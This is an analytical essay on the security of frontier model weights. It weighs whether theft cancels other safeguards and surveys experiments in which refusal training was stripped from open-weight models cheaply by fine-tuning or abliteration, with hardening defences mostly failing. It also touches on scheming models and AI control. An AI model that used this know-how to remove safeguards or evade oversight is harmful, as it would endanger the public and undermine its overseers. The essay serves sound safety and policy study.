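The first row assumes that none of the other measures survives a theft, which is the assumption most favourable to the multiplier argument. Even so, improving those measures does slightly more good than improving security. When the chance of theft rises to 90 per cent, improving security does four times as much good as improving the other measures. The gain from security is the same as before, but the gain from improving the other measures is smaller because they now matter only in the one case in ten where nobody steals the model.

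When *r* is zero, a point of security is worth more than a point of *m* if the chance that the weights stay secure is smaller than *m*. With *m* at 0.4, that means theft must be more than 60 per cent likely. Two people can therefore accept the same formula and disagree about what to work on next, because one thinks theft is nearly certain and the other thinks it is 50 per cent likely.

The survival share matters even more. In the third row, where half the value of the other measures survives a theft, adding ten points to *m* is worth nearly four times as much as taking ten points off *t*. Raising *t* doesn't reverse this. If theft is certain and *q* is zero, a point of security is worth *m*(1 − *r*) and a point of *m* is worth *r*. With *m* at 0.4, the two are equal when *r* is about 0.29. If more than that survives, a point of *m* is worth more at every level of theft risk. The claim that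 security matters most per point therefore fails once about three-tenths of the other measures' value survives theft. Whether that much survives depends on which measures a thief can remove or has reason to keep.

Security is also worth less if the capability can spread without theft. When *q* is 0.5, the gain from cutting *t* is half what it is when *q* is zero, because half the time careless actors would have got the capability anyway. If none of the other measures' value survives a theft, the gain from improving them also halves, so the ranking stays the same. If half their value survives, the gain from security still halves, but the gain from improving *m* falls only from 0.075 to 0.0625.

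*q* depends partly on the period in question. If open-weight models stay about six months behind, as *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts, *q* could be low for the first months after a developer finishes a model and close to 1 a year later. Securing that model would then keep its abilities from everyone else for some months, which could be valuable if people use that time to prepare.

The formula treats *r* as one number, but a model's alignment may survive a theft even if every filter is removed, and a government may keep safeguards that a terrorist group would remove. The formula also treats the quantities as independent, but work on one can change another. A developer that can control a scheming model could use the model to find weaknesses in the developer's security, and so reduce *t*. A participant in the discussion of Stein-Perlman's post similarly argued that as models improve,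 securing them becomes more important, but they also become better at helping with security.

### If the safeguards don't work

Because multiplication is symmetrical, the multiplier argument also makes the value of security depend on the other measures. If they prevent no harm, *m* is zero and so is *V*, however well the developer guards the weights, and security has no value. A developer whose safeguards fail completely can do the harm itself, even if nobody steals its model. Someone who works on safeguards could therefore adapt Stein-Perlman's sentence to say that if the safeguards don't work, approximately nothing else matters, including security.

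Security is still important, but showing that it is necessary isn't enough to rank it above other necessary measures. Stein-Perlman doesn't seem to have concluded that other work can wait. In a later comment, listed on LessWrong under *All of Zach Stein-Perlman's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that the most important things for a relatively responsible company are "control and security". Control is one of the techniques he expects a theft to cancel, so he recommends both the technique and the security that protects it. That fits the formula well, since neither is worth much without the other when *r* is near zero.

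One critic in the original discussion called the sentence "locally invalid", meaning that its conclusion doesn't follow from its premise. The critic's reason was that the world has other problems that are each enough to cause disaster. One example is a failure to learn how to align or steer superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Unless someone finds a solution that covers all of these problems, each of them matters a lot.

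Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that theft leads to disaster and an independent 50 per cent chance that nobody learns to align the next generation of models, which would also lead to disaster. The chance of avoiding both is 25 per cent. Solving either problem alone raises it to 50 per cent, and solving both raises it to 100. The second solution adds twice as much as the first, so progress on either problem makes solving the other more valuable.

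Stein-Perlman's sentence is conditional, which partly answers the critic. If a lab can't stop a leak that is certain to cause a disaster, solving the alignment problem for later models won't save anyone. But the critic's point holds for anyone deciding what to work on now, because they don't know that the leak will happen. They also can't assume that the other problems will be solved without further work once the weights are safe.

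### Harm from the theft itself

The formula covers only the value that security adds to other measures. The direct harm from theft, such as a war fought with an obedient stolen model, must be counted separately. Suppose that the theft of a model would cause extra harm equal to 20 per cent of the harm that *m* measures, and that the thief couldn't get the capability any other way. Cutting the chance of theft by ten points then prevents a further 0.02 of harm on average, however good or bad the developer's safeguards are.

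In the third row of the table, this would double the gain from security, from 0.02 to 0.04. It would also give security some value when *m* is zero. A person who thinks current safety techniques are worthless can still have a good reason to guard the weights, though not because security multiplies the value of those techniques. The formula covers only part of the harm from the lost lead that Aschenbrenner fears. If a developer drops its precautions because a rival has caught up, those precautions lose their value, which lowers *r*. If the rival also uses the stolen model to build weapons, that is an additional harm outside the formula.

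### The price of a percentage point

Ranking the two options also requires knowing their costs. The table compares ten points off *t* with ten points on *m*, but these may not cost the same. In the first row, where the gains are 0.04 and 0.05, security is the better use of money only if it costs less than 80 per cent as much as the alternative. In the second row, security is the better choice even at up to four times the price. In the third, where half the value of the other measures survives, security would have to cost less than about a quarter as much as the alternative.

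People who agree that security is important disagree about how hard it is to improve. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish called security "one of the most tractable problems in the AI safety space". The commenter who described the China scenario thinks it is probably "notably" less tractable than technical safety work, though perhaps more important than technical work done in advance. Both could be right about different attackers. Stopping a criminal gang may take familiar measures that a company has neglected, while stopping a top-priority operation by a major state may take years of work and slow down research throughout the company. How hard it is to gain the next ten points therefore depends on which thieves still have a realistic chance of getting in.

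## The case that securing weights matters little or makes things worse

All of this assumes that better security makes people safer. Some critics think it would barely change the odds of a catastrophe, and others suspect it would speed up the race to build dangerous AI. Muffett, in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, compares weights to Unix source code and copied music, which spread despite efforts to control them. Most of the other critics still want developers to guard their weights to some extent, and several present their arguments only as doubts.

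### Careless developers

Stein-Perlman contrasts a leading lab that could stop leaks with actors who won't deploy a model carefully, but one commenter saw little difference between them. The commenter wrote that no organisation likely to deploy highly capable AI seemed likely to do anything except scale up about as fast as it could. If so, a theft would give a second reckless owner access to a reckless developer's model. The commenter agreed that this was bad, because it means "more samples from the distribution", but didn't think it changed the probabilities drastically.

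How much a second owner matters depends on how dangerous the first one is. Suppose each careless owner has an independent 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A second owner then raises the total risk from 80 per cent to 96. If the chance is only 10 per cent per owner, a second one nearly doubles the risk, from 10 per cent to 19. The argument therefore depends on deep pessimism about the original developer. Someone who thinks that developers are careless but will probably avoid a catastrophe has good reason to worry about theft.

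The chances may not be independent either. If the model has bad aims of its own, both owners face the same problem, and a second copy may add little risk. If the model is obedient and the danger is that its owner will use it to make weapons, the owner matters much more, because a terrorist group is more likely to do that than a company that sells a chatbot.

The Hugging Face attack gives the sceptics some support. OpenAI said it had intentionally left its deployment safeguards off during the test to measure the models' hacking ability. A safeguard the developer has switched off prevents no more harm than one a thief has removed. However, one LessWrong user thought that existing safeguards, such as real-time monitoring, would have stopped the attack if used. If so, the developer had useful protection that a thief might not have.

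Even if theft cancels other safeguards, this criticism suggests that the loss may be small. In the formula, this means a small *m*, the share of harm that other measures would prevent if the weights were secure. If *m* is 0.05, cutting the chance of theft by ten percentage points prevents at most half a per cent of the harm. Getting developers to use better safeguards would then usually be more urgent.

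The commenter still supported work on securing weights, especially for the long run. Another reason given in the same discussion is that governments may eventually take over the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks), and secure weights would give less scrupulous actors a smaller head start during that transition.

### The first developer past the threshold

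The participant who wrote that a thief would always be behind also told Stein-Perlman that he was overrating security, because the main danger comes from whoever first trains a model past some threshold.

Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, gave a fuller version of this view in a discussion started by tlevin, a LessWrong user who had called for both security and transparency. Habryka thinks that if AI kills everyone, it will be because the AI wants to, and that human misuse is very unlikely to be the cause. He argued that an AI with that aim would have its best chance on the world's largest computing clusters, and that the same weights running on a thief's few machines might become equally dangerous only years later. In his view, anyone who describes a scenario in which a "dumb AI" kills everyone needs to explain why a smarter one hasn't already done so.

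A developer that tests its model before using it widely can fall behind a thief who takes the weights as soon as training ends. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January and tests it until April. A government that copies the weights in January and skips the tests could be the first to run the model at scale, if it has enough chips. The programmer antirez considers leaks from inside frontier companies the real risk, rather than open-weight models. He argues that developers test open-weight models before releasing them, and that by then similarly capable models have already been available for some time.

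Habryka also doubted that a small group could do much with a stolen model. He thought dangerous uses would take hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing power, which is hard to acquire secretly, though he said he was quite confused about the cost. Someone replied that extracting the recipe for a biological weapon would take a trivial amount of computing power, and that the thief wouldn't need the model afterwards. Habryka answered that he considered the harm from biological attacks vastly smaller than the risk of extinction from AGI. He thought some harm before AGI might even be useful if it rallied people to stop AGI development, but he was unsure about these indirect effects.

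So the two sides disagree partly about which harms to count and partly about timing. The person who raised biological weapons expects a period of months or even years when an AI could make a dangerous attempt to take over, but people could still stop it. Thefts during that period would matter because each additional owner could let a model make such an attempt. Some attempts might serve as warnings, but others might kill a great many people.

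If the developer's own first run is the main danger, the developer's safeguards provide most of their benefit before a theft can cancel them. They are then valuable even at a company with poor security, and the multiplier argument is wrong about that danger. The argument could still be right about weapons made with a stolen copy.

### A smaller prize for winning

Security could also do harm by making dangerous AI more profitable to build. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum compares two extremes. If anyone could easily steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, so AGI would come only from a rich group that wanted everyone to have it and would fund it as philanthropy. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate everyone else, which would create a huge incentive to invest and race. The writer concludes that each step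 from the first extreme towards the second makes racing more appealing.

The risk of theft could deter a company from training a model. Suppose a training run costs $10 billion and has a 50 per cent chance of producing a model good enough to sell. Such a model earns $40 billion if nobody steals it, but only $4 billion if a thief offers it to the same customers. Without theft, the run brings in $20 billion on average, a profit of $10 billion. If theft is certain, it brings in $2 billion on average, a loss of $8 billion. The company breaks even when theft is about 56 per cent likely, so a higher risk than that should stop it from training the model.

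The writer was puzzled that investors don't act this way. According to the post, state-backed hackers could almost certainly steal a model from any leading lab, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the explicit aim of building AGI.

The example assumes that the thief competes for customers, which may explain the puzzle. An intelligence agency would probably want the model for its own use and wouldn't sell subscriptions. Suppose the developer still earns $32 billion after a theft of that kind. The average profit on the training run is then:

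| Chance of theft | Thief competes for customers | Thief keeps the model for its own use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 50% | $1 billion | $8 billion |
| 100% | −$8 billion | $6 billion |

In the last column, the company trains the model even if theft is certain. Investors may also think theft is less likely than the post suggests, because a sophisticated attack can be very expensive. Brundage notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, reportedly cost around a billion dollars.

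Governments care more than investors do about a rival having the same model, so theft should affect their incentives more. A second post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that security makes winning a race to AGI more valuable and losing it worse. If models are easy to steal, the winner won't be the only state with AGI for long, because the loser can steal what it failed to build. The post describes this effect as plausible but doesn't claim that it is likely, or that better security does harm overall.

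Suppose the United States and China each value being the only country with AGI at 100, both having it at 60, and going without it at 0. If neither can steal the other's model weights, coming first is worth 100 more than coming second. If each is certain to steal from the other, both end up with AGI whoever builds it first, so coming first is worth nothing extra. If only China can steal, coming first is worth 60 more to the United States, which would otherwise go without AGI, and 40 more to China, which would otherwise have it alongside the United States. American security that stopped the theft would raise both figures to 100, giving both countries more reason to race.

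The example treats theft as instant. If a thief needs six months to steal the model, the winner has sole use of it for those six months. The winner may hurry to build a better one before the theft, and careful testing would use up some of the only time it is ahead. Fear of theft could therefore reduce the incentive to enter a race and still make the leader go faster.

Theft can also start a race even if the risk of it discouraged no one beforehand. In tlevin's discussion, a commenter described a scenario like Aschenbrenner's, in which a company builds, for commercial reasons, a model that speeds up research, and China steals it. The American government then protects the company's later models from theft, but the United States has to race to stay ahead. Strong security earlier would have given the United States a larger lead and a better negotiating position.

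Habryka doubted the step in which the government secures the company. He thought protecting weights from a state would be an "unprecedented achievement in computer security", and he expected developers to fail at it by default. If he is right, China could keep stealing later models too, and the argument that theft makes winning less valuable would still apply.

### What rivals can see

Habryka was more worried about uncertainty than about the value of winning. A country that can't steal its rival's model may also be unable to find out how capable that model is. Suppose two countries have equally capable systems, but each thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other is far ahead. Each invests more in case that is true, sees the other doing the same, and invests more again. Countries that can count each other's nuclear weapons have less reason to build more out of fear. Habryka guessed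 that the best arrangement would give the major nations access to each other's models.

A less risky way to do this would be to let a rival use the model over the internet without giving it the weights. Habryka replied that the rival couldn't easily tell whether it was using the best model or one the developer had deliberately weakened. Someone else suggested that spies might provide enough information anyway.

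tlevin saw important differences between models and nuclear weapons. Counting a rival's warheads doesn't give a country any warheads, whereas stealing a model gives it the model, which can then help to build a better one. And a country with several thousand warheads gains almost nothing from more, whereas one that stops improving its AI may fall far behind.

To show how theft could worsen a race, tlevin imagined a country X whose AI can automate 90 per cent of AI research. At full speed, X needs four months to train a significantly better system and another four to reach something close to superintelligence. Its rival, Y, has a fifth of X's computing power, so with a stolen copy it would need about 20 months for each step. But X is very unsure of this estimate and fears that Y could succeed in as little as five months. Without the theft, Y would probably need another 12 to 24 months just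 to match X's current system, so X could count on at least 17 months. It could spend more than half its computing power on safety and still have time to negotiate with Y.

The five months come from a low estimate for one of the two steps, so X might have longer in both cases. Preventing the theft still gives X the extra year. But X might spend that year trying to seize power, which is why tlevin wants the public to know when a developer has such a system. tlevin also accepts that several AGI projects may be better than one if models are unlikely to be misaligned and people are likely to use them for coups or invasions.

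Another LessWrong user thinks that better security would probably make a war between great powers more likely, and compares such security to a missile shield. If one country is about to finish a shield that would let it strike without fear of retaliation, its enemies have a reason to attack while they still can. China might feel similar pressure if the United States were about to build AI with great military power, but if China could steal the model, it would have an alternative to attacking.

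Rivals could also restrain each other without copying weights. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states threaten to sabotage any AI project aimed at dominance, so that each deters the others from trying. They also want developers to keep weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors. But a state has to know about a project to sabotage it in time, so security that keeps out spies as well as thieves could weaken this deterrence.

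These arguments about racing suggest that security has a downside the formula leaves out, which in some cases might outweigh the benefit. They don't show that safeguards survive a theft. The writer who described the two extremes set misuse aside, and said that the case for more security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about misuse. Someone who takes both misuse and racing seriously might favour security at about SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and terrorists but wouldn't stop the leading intelligence agencies from stealing a model.

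### Lost profits

A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post found it plausible that leaks would substantially cut AI companies' profits, because competitors could offer the same models. These companies would then have less money to train new models, so AI would advance more slowly. The commenter thought this slowdown might plausibly do more good than stopping the models from spreading.

A thief who kept the model private would do little damage to the developer's income (see the last column of the table). To do more, the thief would have to publish the model or give it to a competitor of the developer. Another participant doubted that anyone except a sophisticated hacker could steal OpenAI's weights, or that such a hacker would steal them "just to post them on 4chan", an anonymous message board.

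A thief selling access to a stolen model is also unlikely to take many customers from its developer. Banerjee expects that if a thief offered an unreleased model that was better value than anything on the market, the developer would release its own best model and win on price. He thinks another government might pay more than $100 million for stolen weights, but he isn't sure they would be worth that much if open-weight models were only a few months behind. He also assumes that only countries already in the race to AGI would buy them, and such a buyer would probably want the model for its own research.

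A thief who published the model or sold access to it could also expose the theft. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to respond unusually to a secret passphrase, then try the phrase on any model it suspects is a stolen copy. This gives a government that has stolen a model another reason to keep it secret.

According to antirez, a single insider with "the wrong goals" is enough to leak a closed model. If that person believed that everyone should have powerful AI, they might publish the weights, and the developer would then have to compete with free copies of its own model.

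A leak might not hurt developers financially for long. Leading developers already compete with open-weight models, so a leak would mostly cost them what they earn from being ahead of those models, and only until they had a better model to sell. *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that more than a hundred companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter in favour of open-weight models. Some of them profit from open release in other ways, but their support suggests they don't expect free models to ruin them. Slowing the industry down would probably take repeated leaks of its newest models.

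The leaks that hurt a developer's profits most would also do the most to spread dangerous capabilities. Publishing the weights hurts profits because anyone can download them, including people who want to build weapons. A secret theft by one government gives fewer people access to the model but barely affects the developer's income. Anyone who makes this argument therefore accepts that leaks cancel safeguards and is betting that slower progress is worth the loss.

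People who want slower progress could get it without letting models leak. One participant suggested taxing AI development heavily, which might be popular because many people fear losing their jobs. The participant thought that even loud public discussion of such a tax would make investors more uncertain. Strict security might also slow companies' work, including their safety research.

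## Which safety measures survive in a stolen model

Experiments can partly determine the survival share in the earlier formula, though nobody seems to have published a measurement for a stolen frontier model. Open-weight models are the nearest substitute, because anyone who downloads one has all the weights and can use them unmonitored, as a thief could.

### Where the comparison fails

A company that publishes its weights knows that strangers will edit them, so it has some reason to make its safety training hard to remove. A company that keeps its weights private can rely on filters and monitoring, and may never have hardened its model against editing. If that model were stolen, its safety training could be easier to remove than an open-weight model's. The difference may be small, because few open-weight developers seem to prepare their models for hostile editing either. In *Open Technical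 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose developer reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

Safeguards may be harder to remove from a stolen model if it is large. Most of the experiments used models with 70 billion parameters (individual weights) or fewer, and a leading closed model is probably much larger. Retraining a larger model takes more chips, and the thief might have to adapt public tools to an unfamiliar architecture. These obstacles would stop many hobbyists but probably not a group that can steal from a leading lab. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users of open-weight models lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. Few such users will have access to a stolen model unless the thief publishes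 it.

Larger models also do more harm without their safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compares how much accurate, usable help a model gives with harmful requests before and after someone removes its safeguards. In two model families, the difference was greater for larger models. Experiments on small models may therefore accurately show how easily refusals can be removed but understate the resulting harm.

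### Filters and monitoring

Deployment safeguards don't come with the weights, so none survive in a stolen copy. Casper and colleagues say that even filters shipped with open weights are trivial to disable. When the AI testing centre at NIST, the American standards agency, compared closed American models with the Chinese model Kimi K3, it switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most they could do. A stolen model starts in roughly the same condition, without those safeguards.

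The developer also loses the ability to correct mistakes. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI couldn't do that for a stolen model, just as it can't for every copy of gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

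A theft could also weaken the safeguards on the developer's own copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious actors may be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models, where monitoring makes them harder to find. A thief with an exact copy could look for weaknesses in private and then exploit them on the developer's public service.

Some protections might make a stolen copy unusable without making it safer. A developer could lock a model to certified hardware, or encrypt it so that it works only on inputs the developer has also encrypted. Casper and colleagues discuss both as ways to give outsiders limited access. They think hardware locking would be difficult to set up and don't know whether it would be useful. Current encryption methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and frontier models are thousands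 of times larger.

### How easily refusals come off

Meta put extensive work into the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, whose largest version was the most capable open-weight model when released in 2023. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, undid that training with a single GPU and less than $200. The original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, or 95 per cent, while the altered model refused five. The altered model showed no loss of general ability, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 0.62 to 0.63.

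Qi and colleagues got a similar result the same year without access to the model's weights. They used OpenAI's customer fine-tuning service to weaken a closed model's refusals with a tiny set of hostile examples. Lermen and colleagues report that Qi's team also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could accidentally degrade safety training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which reviews several of these experiments, concludes that the problem also affects closed models, but that removing safety training is far cheaper with open weights.

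The cost soon fell further. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50. Only one person has to remove the training, because the result fits in a file of under 100 megabytes that anyone can add to their own copy of the model.

Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on the Llama 2 study, thinks refusals are easy to remove because safety training doesn't erase what the model has already learned from the internet about how people do harmful things. It only trains the model not to repeat them. In *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, Filan asked why refusals should be so much harder to add than to remove. Ladish said he didn't fully understand it, but guessed that refusal is a shallow behaviour that has to cover a very wide range of requests. The developer has to train it for every language and way of asking, he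 suggested, while someone removing it only has to point the model back to what it had already learned.

Newer work has tested more models and checked more carefully whether they keep their abilities after an attack. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, with 40 trials of each attack on each model. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied. It counted only altered models that kept at least 90% of their original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge and reasoning. Every model reached at least 0.74 under its most effective attack. Most of the models were small, but in a smaller set of trials the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

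The limit on lost ability matters because a badly altered model can comply with every request and still be of little use. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit, one version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 looked very harmful by their measure, but its MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59 per cent to 18. A thief who cares about results will take more care to preserve the model's abilities, and the main experiments show that this requires little effort.

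The largest model in this research is GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion parameters. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, cut its refusals by 41 to 89 percentage points on seven sets of harmful requests and detected no loss of ability. The usual version of their method had barely any effect, and they had to adapt it to the model's architecture, so a complicated design can stop someone who only follows published instructions. The model still refused some requests after every edit they tried, including some about violence, sexual content and hate, but those refusals may not matter to a thief who wants help with hacking. Shi and colleagues work for a company and tested a narrow class of edits, whereas a thief could combine several kinds.

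Developers might be getting better at making refusals hard to remove, but the evidence is mixed. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer releases in five pairs of open-weight models, using 972 harmful requests. After one family of removal methods, the newer release's refusal rate was between 1 point lower and 37 points higher than the older one's. After another method, the difference ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Young gave each method a fixed and fairly small budget, so someone who kept trying could still remove the remaining refusals.

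The survival share of refusals is therefore probably a few per cent at most when a skilled thief wants to remove them. A thief might not need to remove them if the developer also stores a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual refusals, beside the public one. The thief could steal that version instead. OpenAI researchers have used a helpful-only version of the company's closed model o3 in tests.

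### Training against tampering

Researchers have tried to build models that keep their safety training when someone edits them. Some methods train the model against simulated attacks, and others disrupt the internal patterns that lead to harmful answers. Their inventors often report that a model can withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. Casper and colleagues found that in tests by other researchers, the best result was only several hundred steps.

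Hossain and colleagues tested five ready-made hardened versions of Llama 3, then applied seven published defences to the model. No defence withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the hardened model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and part came from answers in the wrong format.

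The defences had some success against weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues allowed at most 64 training steps and made only 2 per cent of the data harmful, a tuned defence cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3 from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every defence they tuned this way still ended with a score of at least 0.82. The protection might be useful where a developer sells fine-tuning as a service and can inspect customers' data, but the developer can't restrict how a thief trains a stolen model.

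Young describes a similar pattern in earlier work on Llama 3.1. A different kind of edit still succeeded 79 to 98 per cent of the time against defences designed to resist fine-tuning, compared with 99 per cent without them. A defender therefore has to anticipate every way of changing the weights.

Even a much better defence might not change much. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If a better defence made removing the safeguards a hundred times as expensive, the attack would still cost only a few thousand dollars. Attacking a much larger model would cost more, but an intelligence service could easily afford it. Finding good training data may be harder, though Casper and colleagues aren't sure that this is much of an obstacle.

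### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a stolen model's refusals, whether by prompting or further training, doesn't reveal information the model never learned. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and their co-authors removed material relevant to biological weapons from the training data before training began. According to the explainer *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, the resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models performed close to chance on tests of dangerous biological knowledge but kept their general abilities. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation used in training.

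The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on 300 million tokens (about 225 million words) of the kind of material they had left out. The models still performed far below an unfiltered one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that filtering out biohazard-related text made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning biohazard-related abilities through fine-tuning as the comparison post-training methods did.

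A filtered model could still answer dangerous questions when someone supplied the missing information in the prompt, such as a relevant textbook or scientific paper. The researchers also added another kind of safety training, which helped at first, but none of their defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

Filtering training data is more useful against some thieves than others. A government weapons programme already has the documents and the specialists, so it can supply what the model lacks. A novice who downloads a leaked copy may not know what to look for. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model without the knowledge would also be worse at searching for it, since human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. As far as they know, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

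Filtering may also work only for some subjects. According to Casper and colleagues, studies have succeeded in filtering out whole scientific fields, but not niche topics or simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Hacking is particularly hard to filter because attacking a system and defending it require overlapping knowledge, so a developer that sells coding tools can't easily leave it out. It is also unclear whether larger models, which learn more from less data, need stricter filtering or could work out dangerous methods from harmless material.

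OpenAI had a less encouraging result with gpt-oss-120b, for which it filtered out hazardous biological material and cut several biology datasets by about half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) compared the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data hadn't been cut in this way, and found no substantial difference in biology. This shows that a developer can filter data and gain very little, but it doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, since halving a dataset leaves a lot in it.

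### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace and colleagues also tested what an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of over a million dollars could do with gpt-oss-120b. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without harming the model's general ability. They then trained it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking.

In OpenAI's biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. OpenAI had rated o3 below the "High" danger level on its internal scale. In tests by the outside group SecureBio, the two models performed about equally on average. Further training barely improved the altered model's hacking, which remained worse than o3's. None of the models completed any of the more realistic hacking exercises without hints.

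So the model's refusals gave no lasting protection against this attacker. The results reassured OpenAI mainly because the model wasn't capable enough to do much damage. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) added that another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level on most biology evaluations. A thief would have little reason to steal a closed model if it couldn't do much damage and an open-weight model already matched or nearly matched it.

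The same test would be more informative on a model that someone might steal. A developer already has the weights and expertise to run the test on its best closed model. Its staff could attack a copy without filters, on a budget like the one Wallace and colleagues assumed, and record how much the copy helped with dangerous tasks before and after the attack.

### What a thief wants from alignment

All these experiments concern refusals and dangerous knowledge, so they don't show what happens to a model's deeper aims. Whether those aims survive theft depends more on what the thief wants than on the thief's skill. Stein-Perlman excluded alignment from the safety measures lost to theft, because a careless owner has no reason to reverse it.

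Banerjee mentions mass surveillance and weapons development among the uses for a model without guardrails. A government that stole a model might run projects like these for years, and it would want the model to follow orders, report its results honestly and not sabotage the work. It would therefore have strong reason to keep the training that produces those habits. The model's reluctance to spy on dissidents or plan an attack is probably no more likely to survive than its other refusals.

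A criminal who wants to break into a bank needs a model that won't refuse to help, perhaps for only a few weeks. The criminal won't deliberately make the model treacherous, but won't spend much on checking whether it is. If the edit that removes refusals also damages the model's honesty, the criminal may never notice, or may not care as long as they get the money.

Ladish described how the safety tax could lead even a state to remove training that keeps the model safe for its owner. Someone who has just stolen a model is probably behind in the race and in a hurry, so they would be tempted to remove the training to get a more powerful tool at once. He gave this as a specific story, not a forecast, and doubted that fine-tuning would align a very advanced system in the first place.

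His story applies best to habits with an obvious drawback for the operator. A model that stops to ask for approval before every risky step wastes time, and the thief can see the delay. The operator loses nothing when the model also refrains from secretly plotting against them. The thief would therefore be better off removing the first habit and keeping the second, at least if the two can be separated.

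A thief could still damage alignment by accident. A foreign service would probably retrain the model for its own language and tasks. In *TamperBench*, fine-tuning on harmless material made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Young also cites a study in which removing refusals made a model more optimistic in decisions unrelated to refusal. These results weakly suggest that changing one disposition can shift others, but neither shows a well-meaning model becoming a scheming one.

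A thief might also retrain a stolen model out of distrust. The thief would think of Banerjee's idea of a hidden passphrase that identifies a stolen copy, and a government might fear that a rival's model contains worse hidden behaviors. If it can't check for them, it may try to train away the suspected behaviors and remove good dispositions in the process.

Developers may be able to instil good dispositions earlier in training, which the explainer on open-weight models suggests might make them harder to remove. It describes a study in which researchers added more text about well-behaved AI to the early training data. Misaligned behaviour fell from 45 per cent to 9 per cent, and part of the effect lasted through the usual later training. However, it is much easier for a disposition to survive ordinary training than a thief's deliberate attempt to remove it.

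If a state stole the model, perhaps more than half of its dependability would survive. Any disposition that gets in the thief's way would probably be mostly lost. These guesses are based almost entirely on incentives, and they assume that the original model was aligned, which its developer may not know.

### Whether thieves would copy safety methods

A thief could easily copy published methods for AI control, but even a worried government might skip them in the hurry that Ladish described.

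There seems to be no direct evidence either way, since no public case shows a thief running a stolen frontier model. Open-weight developers offer a weak comparison. They could all have copied OpenAI's hostile fine-tuning test, yet Casper and colleagues found no such tests in the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models. But that test protects strangers from the model's users, while control protects the operator from the model, so a government might ignore the risk to strangers and still take the risk to itself seriously.

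Another comparison is with people who download open-weight models. Thousands of versions with disabled safeguards are available, so some users want them. Nobody can easily count the organisations that download a model, leave its refusals in place and run the recommended filters. A survey of companies and government offices that run open-weight models on their own machines would help show which protections they kept, which they removed and how much each one slowed them down. Another useful study would take a model whose dispositions had tested as good, have a separate team adapt it to ordinary work, and then test the dispositions again.

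### Laws, chips and other outside defences

A company's commitments do not bind someone who steals its model, but defences outside the company still apply. Criminal law forbids fraud, sabotage and murder, whatever software the criminal uses. It can deter an insider from selling weights and punish a gang that uses them, but it does little to deter a foreign intelligence service.

Export controls on chips won't stop a government from running a few copies of a stolen model, but they can make it hard to run hundreds of thousands of copies to automate research. They do almost nothing to stop a group that needs only a few good answers about a pathogen.

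Sellers of synthetic DNA can check an order in the same way whether a person or a stolen model designed the sequence, but only some sellers check. Software patches also still protect against a stolen model, and the developer can use its own copy of the model to find flaws and report them for repair. The stolen copy will tend to find the same flaws, but the thief can't exploit those that have already been fixed. Many organisations install patches late or never, however, which leaves the thief plenty of targets.

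Estimates of how much harm these defences would prevent against someone with a frontier model are largely guesswork. Wallace and colleagues expect that continued open releases will need broader investment in society's resilience to biological and cyber threats, and the same investment would help after a theft.

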